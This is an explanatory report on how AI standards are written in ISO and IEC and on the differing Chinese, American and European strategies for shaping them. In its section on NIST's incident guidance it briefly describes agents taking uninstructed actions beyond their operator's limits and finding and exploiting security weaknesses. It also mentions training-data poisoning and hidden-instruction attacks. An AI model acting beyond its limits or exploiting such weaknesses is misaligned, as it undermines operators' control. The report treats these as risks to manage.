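# National leadership in AI standards and safety: strategies, costs and the role of standards bodies

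## How AI standards are written and how they come to bind

A standard is a published document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) define terms such as "robustness", or set out how a company should manage the risks of its systems or how a tester should measure a model's error rate. Following a standard is voluntary in principle, but it can become very hard to avoid once a law cites it or a large customer asks for it, so governments try to shape standards while they are being drafted. China organises its participation through the state. The United States relies mostly on its companies, the European Union passes laws that rely on standards for their detail, and Britain and others have invested in safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Each approach aims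 at standards leadership, a country's ability to turn its proposals into standards that others use.

### Kinds of standard

AI standards come in four kinds, which differ greatly in what they require of a developer. A terminology standard only defines words, as ISO/IEC 22989 has done for AI since 2022. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for risk, what records staff keep and how often managers review them. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. An outside body can certify in writing that a company meets its requirements, but the certificate covers the organisation and does not score any model.

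A test-method standard describes how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers measuring how well machine-learning systems sort items into categories. It helps laboratories get comparable results but does not set a passing score. A performance standard specifies the result required. Bicycle-helmet standards, for example, limit the shock that may reach a dummy head when a helmet drops from a fixed height. Few AI standards set such limits. Most of the documents that the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC had published by 2024 concern vocabulary, processes or methods of assessment.

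*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describes companies that are unsure which to follow.

### The bodies and who may take part

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, have countries as members. One national body represents each country and casts its vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) does this for the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) does it for China. ISO and IEC run their information-technology work through a joint committee, JTC 1, which has had an AI subcommittee, SC 42, since 2017. SC 42 has about forty participating members, which must vote and contribute, and about twenty-five observers, which may comment and attend.

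A company joins SC 42 indirectly, through its home country's mirror committee, which works out the country's position. The American committee, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, includes Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, San Jose State University, the State Department and the National Security Agency. Nokia, Philips and Mitsubishi Electric also have seats through their American units, so a "national" position can reflect the views of foreign companies. Outside organisations can take part in SC 42 as liaisons without a vote. These include the European Commission, UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation.

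Other bodies draw their members differently.

| Body | Who decides | How a company takes part |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | Through the mirror committee at home |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency | Governments, joined by companies on texts without regulatory weight | Directly, as a paying member |
| IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States | Individual engineers or, in some projects, companies | Directly |
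| CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC | National bodies of more than thirty European countries | Through the mirror committee at home |
| ETSI, the European telecommunications body | Mainly companies, with public authorities and research organisations | Directly, as a paying member, from any continent |

CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

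### One proposal, from idea to publication

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have followed a single rulebook, the new edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. It replaced the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1 (ISO, 2026) and introduced stricter deadlines.

If South Korea's national body wanted a standard for recording what AI agents do (agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), it could first ask SC 42 to register the idea as a preliminary item. The item lapses if no formal proposal is made within 24 months. Ideas also come from SC 42's public workshops, where ISO/IEC JTC 1 says several projects originated.

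The formal step is a new work item proposal. Under the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the Koreans must justify the project, name a project leader, and supply a first draft or an outline. The participating members then have 12 weeks to vote, though the chair can cut this to eight. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and a vote against counts only if it comes with a reason. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members that voted yes must also promise experts, which stops projects that many countries support but too few will work on.

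A working group then writes the text. When its experts agree on a working draft, the secretariat sends it to the whole committee as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks. The committee must respond to every comment from national bodies, and further drafts follow until the chair finds consensus. Consensus means general agreement with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". It does not require unanimity, so a country that keeps objecting has a right to be heard but no veto. The chair may skip the committee draft stage if the working group's experts already agree.

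The enquiry draft comes next. All national bodies of ISO and IEC, including those that never joined SC 42, have 12 weeks to vote on it. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and issues a final draft for a six-week vote, after which nobody may change the technical content.

The three votes and the consultation take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting the time spent drafting and answering comments. The whole project has 36 months to reach the final stage of approval. ISO and IEC automatically cancel it if it misses that deadline or has not reached the enquiry vote six months before it, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year.

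### Where influence lies

Much of the text is already fixed by the time the votes take place. The country that makes the proposal usually has the first advantage, because everyone else comments on its outline or draft and its nominee normally leads the project. The project leader manages the drafting and steers the discussion. Since October 2026 a committee may also appoint a project editor, who keeps the text in order under the working group's instructions. If there is no editor, the leader does this too.

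Every project must now belong to a working group, which makes the convenor who leads the group more important. The committee appoints a convenor for up to three years and may renew the term without limit. Over the years, convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China have led SC 42's five working groups. The groups work by consensus and take no formal national votes, so the number of experts a country sends matters. A committee may cap this number but is not required to. A country that sends ten experts can answer objections the same day and follow several drafts at once, where a single expert would have to choose among them.

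One national body serves as the secretariat for the whole committee. It prepares the drafts and the agenda, compiles the comments, and recommends whether a draft should move forward. It also nominates the chair, who decides whether consensus exists. According to ISO, ANSI is the secretariat for SC 42, and Wael William Diab is chair until the end of 2027. ANSI also nominated Laura Lindsay, who will chair the parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029, according to ISO's board resolutions (2026).

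These posts come with limits. Chairs, convenors, project leaders and secretariats must all put aside their national position, the chair has no vote, and any two participating members can force a meeting on a draft that the secretariat wants to move forward. An officeholder who openly favoured one country would also lose the trust that makes the post useful. But a post reliably gives its holder early knowledge and influence over the order and wording of the work, which may matter more than a vote in a committee that rarely has split votes. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) run from number 344 to number 377, and all passed unanimously unless the record notes otherwise.

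### The approval rule

An enquiry draft or final draft is approved only if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes are against.

If 30 participating members split 21 to 9 and no other country votes, the draft fails. The 21 votes in favour are 70 per cent of the total, enough for the two-thirds test, but the nine against are 30 per cent, which is over the one-quarter limit. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs the support of at least three-quarters of them, which means at least 23 out of 30.

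Small changes in the voting can reverse the result. ISO and IEC do not count abstentions or votes against that lack technical comments. If two of the nine opponents abstain, the tally becomes 21 to 7, and the draft passes with exactly one-quarter against. It also passes if ten countries from outside the committee vote yes, because nine objections out of 40 votes are only 22.5 per cent. The committee could also avoid the one-quarter limit by recirculating the failed draft as a Technical Specification, a lighter document for subjects that are still developing. This needs the support of only two-thirds of the participating members, so the committee could publish it on the same 21 to 9 vote.

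National bodies used this rule in a dispute over ISO/IEC 29500, a Microsoft file format for office documents. The draft failed in September 2007. After a meeting to address the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes, and the draft passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against, as Quality Digest reported. Since opposition was lower overall than among participating members, the countries outside the committee must have been much more supportive of the draft than those inside it. A country that wants to pass or block a standard therefore has reason to canvass national bodies that took no part in the work.

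### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard becomes binding most directly when a law cites it. A legislature or regulator can require the standard outright, or treat those who follow it as having met a legal duty. The EU does the latter and calls it a presumption of conformity. If the law cites a dated edition, later revisions have no legal effect until someone amends the law, but if it gives no date, the standards body can change what the law requires by revising the standard.

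Governments can also make standards binding through procurement. Faveri and colleagues class procurement requirements, along with taxes and grants, as part of a government's "power of the purse", and note that several American states have added such requirements for AI. A supplier that wants the contract then has to meet the standard, though no law obliges it to. Private contracts work the same way and can reach further, since a large buyer may require its suppliers to meet the standard, and they may require the same of theirs. An insurer can ask for certification before it offers cover.

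Liability also makes standards bind, but more slowly. When a product causes harm, a court may ask whether the maker took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what careful firms do. Legislators can write that link into statute. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination and gave them a possible defence if they followed ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Such a standard remains formally voluntary, but ignoring it becomes a legal risk.

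Trade law also pushes governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. Where a relevant international standard exists or is close to completion, a member state must use it as a basis for its technical regulation, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Peru enforced this rule in 2002, when it won a case against the European Communities, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species although the international food standard allowed others.

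A country whose approach to AI becomes an ISO/IEC standard therefore gains an argument against foreign rules that depart from it. The argument is weaker for AI sold as an online service, because the agreement covers trade in goods and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches such services. A second weakness is that the agreement doesn't list approved standards bodies. Instead, the WTO's committee has adopted six principles for judging whether a standard is international, including openness, consensus and attention to developing countries, and IEEE can try to meet them just as ISO can.

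### How ISO and IEC texts enter Europe

Members of ISO and IEC may republish an international standard as their own national standard but are not required to. When CEN or CENELEC adopts a European standard, however, all of that body's members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links IEC with CENELEC. Both aim to keep the international and European bodies from writing the same standard twice. The two sides can agree on which will lead the drafting and then vote on the text in parallel, so that it becomes an international and a European standard at about the same time. The European bodies can also adopt an existing international standard, as they did with SC 42's vocabulary standard, which became EN ISO/IEC 22989.

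One successful ISO project can therefore replace the national standards of more than thirty countries. This gives Chinese, American and Japanese experts a way to influence European standards, although their countries have no vote in CEN. European countries, in turn, can bring a shared position to ISO, where each has its own vote.

### Measuring leadership

Counting the posts a country holds is the easiest of the four common ways to measure its standards leadership, because committees publish the names, but nationality can be misleading. SC 42's secretariat is American, and its chair, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), is a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, the American research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. One could credit the chair's post to the United States or to a Chinese group, but would learn little either way about the standards SC 42 produces.

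Counting the projects a country leads measures its standards work more directly, but a short report on use cases counts as much as a standard that a whole law depends on. A count of proposals also includes those the committee later cancels.

Adoption in other countries' rules is better evidence, because it shows that governments with no stake in the drafting found the text useful or could not avoid it. But adoption takes years to appear, and credit is hard to assign when experts from twenty countries have rewritten the original proposal. The last measure is use by firms, which can be estimated from certificates, contracts and product documents. This measure includes standards that succeed without legal backing, but firms rarely report standards they follow without certification, so the figures favour management-system standards. The definition of leadership requires that others take up the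 result, which adoption and use show more directly than posts and projects, since those show how much a country puts in.

Published scores tend to rely on what is easy to check. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a recent example. The conference, an international organisation with its seat in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The indicator for standards consists of five questions with a yes or no answer:

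- Does the country have national AI standards, including international ones it has copied unchanged?
- Is it a participating member of SC 42?
- Does it have a certification or testing scheme for AI?
- Has it published, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024?
- Does it have a public plan for AI standardisation?

A country with five yes answers is in Tier S, the highest. Tier A requires national standards, membership of SC 42 and one other yes answer. Tier B requires national standards and one other yes answer, and Tier D is for countries with almost no yes answers. About two-thirds of the 24 countries reached Tier S or A, which made standards one of the strongest of the 22 indicators.

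The World Internet Conference presents this as a measure of readiness and rightly warns against reading it as a ranking. None of the five questions covers posts, projects, adoption abroad or use by firms. Any national body can be a participating member of SC 42 if it signs up and keeps voting. The indicators closest to measuring influence are elsewhere in the assessment, and cover whether foreign institutions use a country's AI benchmarks and whether its organisations hold certificates. A country could reach Tier S by copying an SC 42 standard in 2025, joining the committee, setting up a certification scheme and publishing a plan, even if no other country uses anything it has written.

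## China's case for state-organised participation

The Chinese government holds that a country should not leave international standards to whichever companies take an interest. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) made this case at a press conference on 24 November 2026. In *China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards*, Wang (2026) reports that Sun Wei of SAMR's standards department said that ministries, regions, leading firms and research institutes work together to turn Chinese industrial practice into standards that other countries can copy.

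The economic argument for state organisation is that firms left to themselves will tend to do less standards work than would be best for the country. Chinese firms and cities use AI on a large scale in factories, warehouses and water systems, and the engineers who run these systems know a good deal about which procedures work. But a firm that lends an engineer to a committee for three years bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use the finished standard on the same terms. The state can make up the shortfall by choosing subjects, dividing the work and ensuring that somebody attends every meeting. SAMR describes the results as "global public goods", according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

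Chinese officials also want to catch up. Fu (2026), in *China leads 29 foundational international AI standards*, describes a change from "active participation" to leading. The *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), from the industry ministry's China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), credits the EU's AI Act with a "Brussels effect", meaning that EU rules spread to countries that had no part in making them. Standards may likewise spread to countries that stay out of the drafting.

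### From national plan to international proposal

China's standards work starts with state plans. The country's leadership issued a National Standardisation Outline in 2021, and 18 bodies, including the central bank and the Ministry of Public Security, signed SAMR's *Action Plan for Implementing the National Standardisation Outline* (2024). AI has had its own plan since 2020. The current one, the industry ministry's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), covers everything from computing power to applications and is meant to give Chinese industry an early lead. The ministry issued it with the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the Standardization Administration, as Chen (2024) reported in *National Industrial Standards for AI Announced*. By 2026, China aims to set more than 50 new national and industry standards, take part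 in more than 20 international ones, and have more than 1,000 companies adopt and promote the new standards, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024).

China then tries out standards at home. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published safety requirements for generative AI services as a technical document in February 2024. Developers worked with it for a year before a revised version became national standard GB/T 45654 in 2025. SAMR also has a lighter kind of guidance document for subjects that are still changing quickly. It approved 16 of these on 30 April 2026, according to its announcement (2026), starting with a framework for grading how intelligent AI devices are.

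Companies and institutes then send experts to the international committees. Wang and Cao (2026) report in *China leads first international standards proposal on generative AI governance* that China has nearly 400 registered experts in the AI work of ISO and IEC. It has 155 registrations in SC 42, the main AI subcommittee, and is represented in every working group. An engineer in two groups may be counted twice in the SC 42 figure. Sun gave no number for convenors or project editors.

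The Standardization Administration files China's proposals in ISO and IEC. One approved project, on AI models for running city services, has experts from 16 countries, more than the five that ISO and IEC require even in a large committee. In the ITU, companies can file texts themselves, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were filing texts on facial recognition. Fu reports that China also initiated ISO's technical committee on innovative logistics, which more than 30 countries have joined, and runs its secretariat.

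The last step, translation, can spread Chinese standards without the approval of international bodies. China has published 15 of its national AI standards in foreign languages, including English, Khmer and Lao, according to Beijing News's *EU adopts China-led international standard on AI data quality* (2026). Their subjects include large models and server performance tests, and SAMR expects them to lower certification costs for Chinese exporters. China has also begun joint AI standards projects with Laos and Cambodia and signed a memorandum with Russia. If a Cambodian ministry requires a Chinese test in a tender, a Chinese supplier has probably passed it already.

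### What the November 2026 figures count

Sun reported that China has led 78 international AI standards in ISO and IEC. Of these, 29 are foundational, on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, and SAMR coordinated 15 technical bodies to develop them. (SAMR is also translating 78 *national* standards into 12 languages. The two figures have nothing to do with each other.)

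China's target in the 2024 guidelines was only to take part in more than 20 international standards by 2026. Either China far exceeded that target or the figures in the two documents cover different things. A standard for smart water systems, for instance, may not have counted as an AI standard in 2024.

"Led" here covers projects at any stage. Sun's phrase, *qiantou yanzhi*, means roughly "took the lead in developing", and SAMR did not divide the 78 into proposals, drafts and published standards. Fu reports the stage of a few examples, as do Wang and Cao.

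| Subject | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data quality process framework (ISO/IEC 5259-4) | Published in July 2024 |
| Predictive maintenance of industrial equipment, part 1 | Published |
| Smart water: general management, and data management | Two standards, both published |
| AI models for running smart cities | Approved as a project |
| Industrial smart terminals; evaluation of smart manufacturing | In development |
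| Risks of generative AI | Proposal, with a text in preparation |

That makes four published standards. The true number is surely higher, since officials were only giving examples, but the figure of 78 includes projects that have not yet produced a standard a company can buy and follow. Some may never be published, because ISO and IEC cancel projects that miss their deadlines.

### Safety in the strategy

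Chinese policy uses the word *anquan* in both its senses, safety and security. The 2024 guidelines call on planners to pursue "high-quality development and high-level safety" together. CESI looks after the national committee that mirrors SC 42, while TC260 handles most of the work on *anquan*.

TC260 published an advisory AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society. It grades them by where the system is used, how capable the system is and how many people use it or are affected by it, and includes loss of human control among the risks to prepare for.

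TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services are much more specific. A developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions, test its model on at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent of those. Unacceptable answers include those that are discriminatory and those that violate "core socialist values", though few other countries would consider the latter a safety issue.

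China's international proposal addresses more widely shared concerns. It is a guideline on managing the risks of generative AI, which China is preparing with several other countries. It covers deepfakes, which China's own rule on labelling AI-generated content also addresses, and model "poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. SAMR describes it as the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. Shen's *Generative AI risk governance has a "Chinese solution"* (2026), published by the state news site China.com.cn, is premature because other countries can still rewrite or reject the text. The guideline would also advise developers rather than set requirements for them.

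China also wants new forums for AI governance. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the 2024 guidelines list it among the policies they implement. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit that November. The action plan that China published alongside Li's proposal relies on the ITU, ISO and IEC for technical standards, so the new organisation would be more a political forum than a rival standards body.

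The World Internet Conference already brings companies and officials together on standards. Wei Kai of CAICT, another institute of the industry ministry, led work on the conference's *Global AI Standards Development Report* (2025) with John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as the ITU, Nokia's Shanghai company and an EU-funded project that tracks Chinese standards.

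### What Europe did with ISO/IEC 5259-4

At the November press conference, CESI's vice president Fan Kefeng cited ISO/IEC 5259-4, a China-led standard on data quality, as evidence that China's standards work is used abroad. Beijing News quotes Fan as saying that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted the standard and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in the EU.

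The claim grew over the next three days. By 26 November the National Data Administration was citing more than 30 European countries, according to Yicai's *China-led standard becomes key technical reference in 30-plus European countries* (2026). It also credited the text to a national data committee that first met in October 2024, three months after ISO and IEC published the standard. On 27 November the *People's Daily* replaced "reference" with "important basis" in *China has led 78 international AI standards* (2026).

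The standard describes how any organisation can manage the quality of the data it uses to train and evaluate AI. It covers the data from setting requirements through collection, labelling and preparation to disposal, and includes guidance for several types of machine learning.

Europe has adopted it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) records that JTC 21, the European AI committee, had voted by September 2024 to adopt the 5259 series. According to the foreword to the European edition, CEN approved Part 4 without change on 18 May 2025, and its members in 34 countries had until November to make it a national standard. This is probably where "more than 30 European countries" comes from, though the 34 include Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, which are outside the EU.

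Such adoption is routine. Parts 1 to 3 of the series became European standards in the same month, as a list from Moldova's standards institute (2025) shows. By June 2025 CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) notes that most came from ISO and IEC.

A standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Estonia's standards catalogue shows no EU directive or regulation linked to Part 4. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the citation of a different standard, EN 18286, a European standard on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

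For data, JTC 21 is writing a standard of its own, prEN 18284. According to StandICT.eu's summary, it will provide ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, criteria that closely follow Article 10 of the Act. James Davenport, who leads the working group, presented the draft and a separate one on bias in June 2025. His slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), take terminology from an ISO standard on transparency but do not mention 5259.

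The Commission's Joint Research Centre had explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* why Europe might need its own text. It noted that ISO and IEC documents tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It added that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

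A company can still use 5259-4 to organise its data work and show the records to an assessor. ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards agency, links to the 5259 series in its information sheet on AI Act standards. *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act*, by Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis at Trinity College Dublin, compares the Act's data rules with the series. Fan's term "technical reference" is therefore generous but defensible. The *People's Daily* version is wrong if "basis" means a legal basis.

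### Volume, coordination and consensus

Critics of the Chinese approach doubt that leading many standards projects amounts to influence. Local governments in China have paid firms for leading international standards, which rewards them for starting projects whether or not anyone needs the result. Huawei's New IP, a plan to redesign the internet's basic protocols, failed to advance in the ITU despite official support. Although ISO/IEC 5259-4, one of China's better examples, became a national standard in 34 countries, the European committee JTC 21 wrote a different text for the legal work. Defenders can fairly answer that most proposals are adopted less widely than this, and that a country learns how to lead standards work by doing it often.

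The second complaint is that state coordination distorts consensus. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, although they should keep in touch with their national body. If a ministry settles the position beforehand, ten Chinese engineers may all present that position, and other experts may mistake their agreement for independent support.

Chinese firms do not always vote together in standards bodies, but they may face public criticism at home when they don't. In 2016 the members of 3GPP, the industry group that writes mobile standards, had to choose error-correcting codes for 5G. Lenovo at first supported a code favoured by the American company Qualcomm over the one that Huawei favoured, but backed Huawei's code in a later round. Huawei did not complain. When Chinese internet users learned in 2018 of Lenovo's initial choice, however, they accused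 it of disloyalty, and its founder had to defend the company in public.

The Chinese side can reply that every large economy coordinates, and that in ISO and IEC each country has one vote however many experts it sends. This gives Europe an advantage. If the only votes on a draft come from 30 participating members, eight votes against will block it. Eight European countries can agree to do that, whereas China has to persuade seven other countries. The EU also funds participation through its StandICT programme, which has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, an average of nearly €8,000 each, partly to align their contributions with what the Commission calls "EU priorities".

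This is a good answer about ballots, but it is weaker for bodies such as 3GPP, where companies vote and a government that can steer ten of them gains ten votes. It also ignores that governments differ in what they can do to a firm that disagrees. The EU can decline to fund an expert, while China's internet regulator, which helped to issue the 2024 guidelines, also decides which generative AI services may open to the public. A Chinese developer therefore has more reason to avoid a quarrel over a standard. It is hard to know how often this changes what Chinese experts say in SC 42, because the working groups take no formal votes and the committee's plenary decisions are nearly always unanimous.

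## The American case for standards that follow the market

American policy assumes that if most of the world's developers build on American chips, models and software, they will also adopt the interfaces, file formats and working habits that come with them, whatever a standards committee in Geneva decides. The White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". An ecosystem here means a set of AI products together with the companies, tools and developers that depend on them.

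On this view, a government best promotes its country's standards by helping its companies grow and sell abroad. It should also avoid prescriptive rules, since a rule written for this year's systems may obstruct next year's. The plan quotes Vice President Vance's argument that heavy regulation unfairly benefits incumbents, presumably because start-ups can't afford the compliance departments that large companies can. In *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the R Street Institute welcomed the change from what it called the "fear-based" policy of the Biden years.

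The plan still gives the federal government over 90 actions to take, several of which concern standards, according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The Commerce Department is to help groups of companies sell complete packages of hardware, models, software and standards to allied countries. NIST, the American standards agency, is to bring companies, public bodies and academics together to develop national standards faster in sectors such as healthcare and energy. All of these are non-binding policy goals, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025).

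The plan criticises much of the AI work of international bodies, naming the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. It argues that too many of their efforts favour burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or show the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The list omits ISO and IEC but ends with "and others". The State and Commerce Departments are to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence". The plan sets no budget for this task and no target for experts or proposals, whereas China's 2024 guidelines specified how many international standards to work on.

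Standards committees can matter even if the largest ecosystem wins. WTO rules push governments towards international standards, so an American company could dominate a market and still face a foreign regulation based on a text its competitors wrote.

### How a voluntary framework spreads

The United States relied on private standards long before AI. Since March 1996, a federal law has required agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies in place of their own wherever this is lawful and practical. ANSI, which holds the secretariat of SC 42, is a private non-profit organisation. NIST is part of the Commerce Department but does not regulate AI companies. It researches measurement, convenes experts and publishes guidance.

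Its best-known guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which more than 240 organisations helped to write. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants would first decide who is responsible for the model (govern) and work out whom its mistakes could harm (map). It would then test how often the model wrongly rejects applicants from different groups (measure), and use the results to decide whether to fix, limit or withdraw it (manage). The framework sets no maximum error rate. This makes it easy to adopt in any industry, but it also lets two banks follow it while accepting very different error rates.

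Companies adopt such a framework because customers ask about it, because it may help them in court, or because they expect it to become a requirement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells clients that those who take part early in NIST's work on AI agents may shape practical standards before those standards influence procurement and supervisors' actions. A framework can also spread through products. If a cloud provider builds the four functions into the forms its customers fill in, a firm in Brazil may follow NIST's method without having heard of NIST.

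The White House is less reluctant to set requirements when the government is the buyer. The action plan calls for federal contracts to go only to large language model developers who ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity, inclusion and climate change from the framework. Foreign users may reasonably ask how stable a framework is if each new administration can order changes to it. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework, along with an idea for a critical infrastructure version.

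### From the 2019 plan to the work on agents

In February 2019 President Trump ordered NIST to plan the government's part in AI standards, and NIST published the plan that August. It recommended better coordination between agencies, more research into measuring trustworthiness, partnerships with companies, and cooperation with friendly countries. A second plan, published in July 2024 under an order by President Biden, covered engagement abroad. It listed terminology, test methods and ways to show the origin of digital content as both urgent and ready for standards, and other subjects as needing more research first. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The two plans nevertheless share a main idea, which is that the private sector should lead and the government should send experts and do research.

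The Biden administration had also set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as companies' main government contact for testing or joint research on commercial AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its documents use "SI" to cover ordinary AI systems.

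Much of the centre's recent standards work concerns agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, describes three parts of the initiative: helping industry write agent standards and lead in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April, and planned meetings from April about barriers to adoption in particular sectors. Identity matters because a bank, for example, must be able to check whether an agent is acting for a real customer and what that customer has allowed it to do. In October, Booth (2026) continued the work on identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series.

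The centre's work on incidents shows how NIST turns workshop discussions into published guidance. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and discussed both attacks on AI systems and harm that the systems themselves cause. In October the centre and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set by its operator. An event does not count if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because the attacker instructed it.

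The document recommends that developers give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to stop them quickly. Developers should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" security weaknesses. After an incident, developers should notify the government and share information publicly. The document sets no penalty for companies that do none of this.

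Companies also write some of the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale published DualChem in October through a partnership with the centre. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

### What is in force in late 2026

Most federal documents on AI standards and safety ask companies to act and do not oblige them to.

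| Measure | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Voluntary guidance for any organisation |
| America's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Policy goals for federal agencies |
| Executive order on ideological bias in AI | July 2025 | Affects developers that sell language models to the government |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Research, guidelines and consultation |
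| Companies' safety accord | September 2026 | Voluntary promises |
| Key practices for incidents | October 2026 | Voluntary guidance for developers and testers |
| Guide to measuring "uplift" | November 2026 | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

Evaluators could use NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. For example, they could measure how much a model helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work.

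Some states have passed binding laws on the most capable models. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed letting the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The same month a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Such a law would make it harder for a later president to abolish the centre or change its purpose.

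### A de facto standard: the Model Context Protocol

A formal standard is one that a recognised body has voted to adopt, and it remains a standard even if nobody uses it. A de facto standard is a format or method that becomes standard without a vote, because so many people use it that others find it hard to use anything else. It loses that status when people switch to another.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data such as a calendar or a company's sales records, is a good example in AI. Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connection for every pair of application and tool, so ten applications and 50 tools could need 500 connections. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 60 implementations.

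On the tool's side, a small program called a server sends the application a list of what the tool can do and what information it needs. The application passes the list to the model. When the model calls the tool, the application sends the server a request in the agreed format and returns the result to the model. The model can therefore use a tool that the model's developer had never heard of.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024, free for anyone to use. OpenAI, its main competitor, announced support in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft followed within two months. As more tools supported the protocol, it became more useful to application developers, and their new applications gave toolmakers more reason to support it. An ISO project might not have produced a full first draft over the same period.

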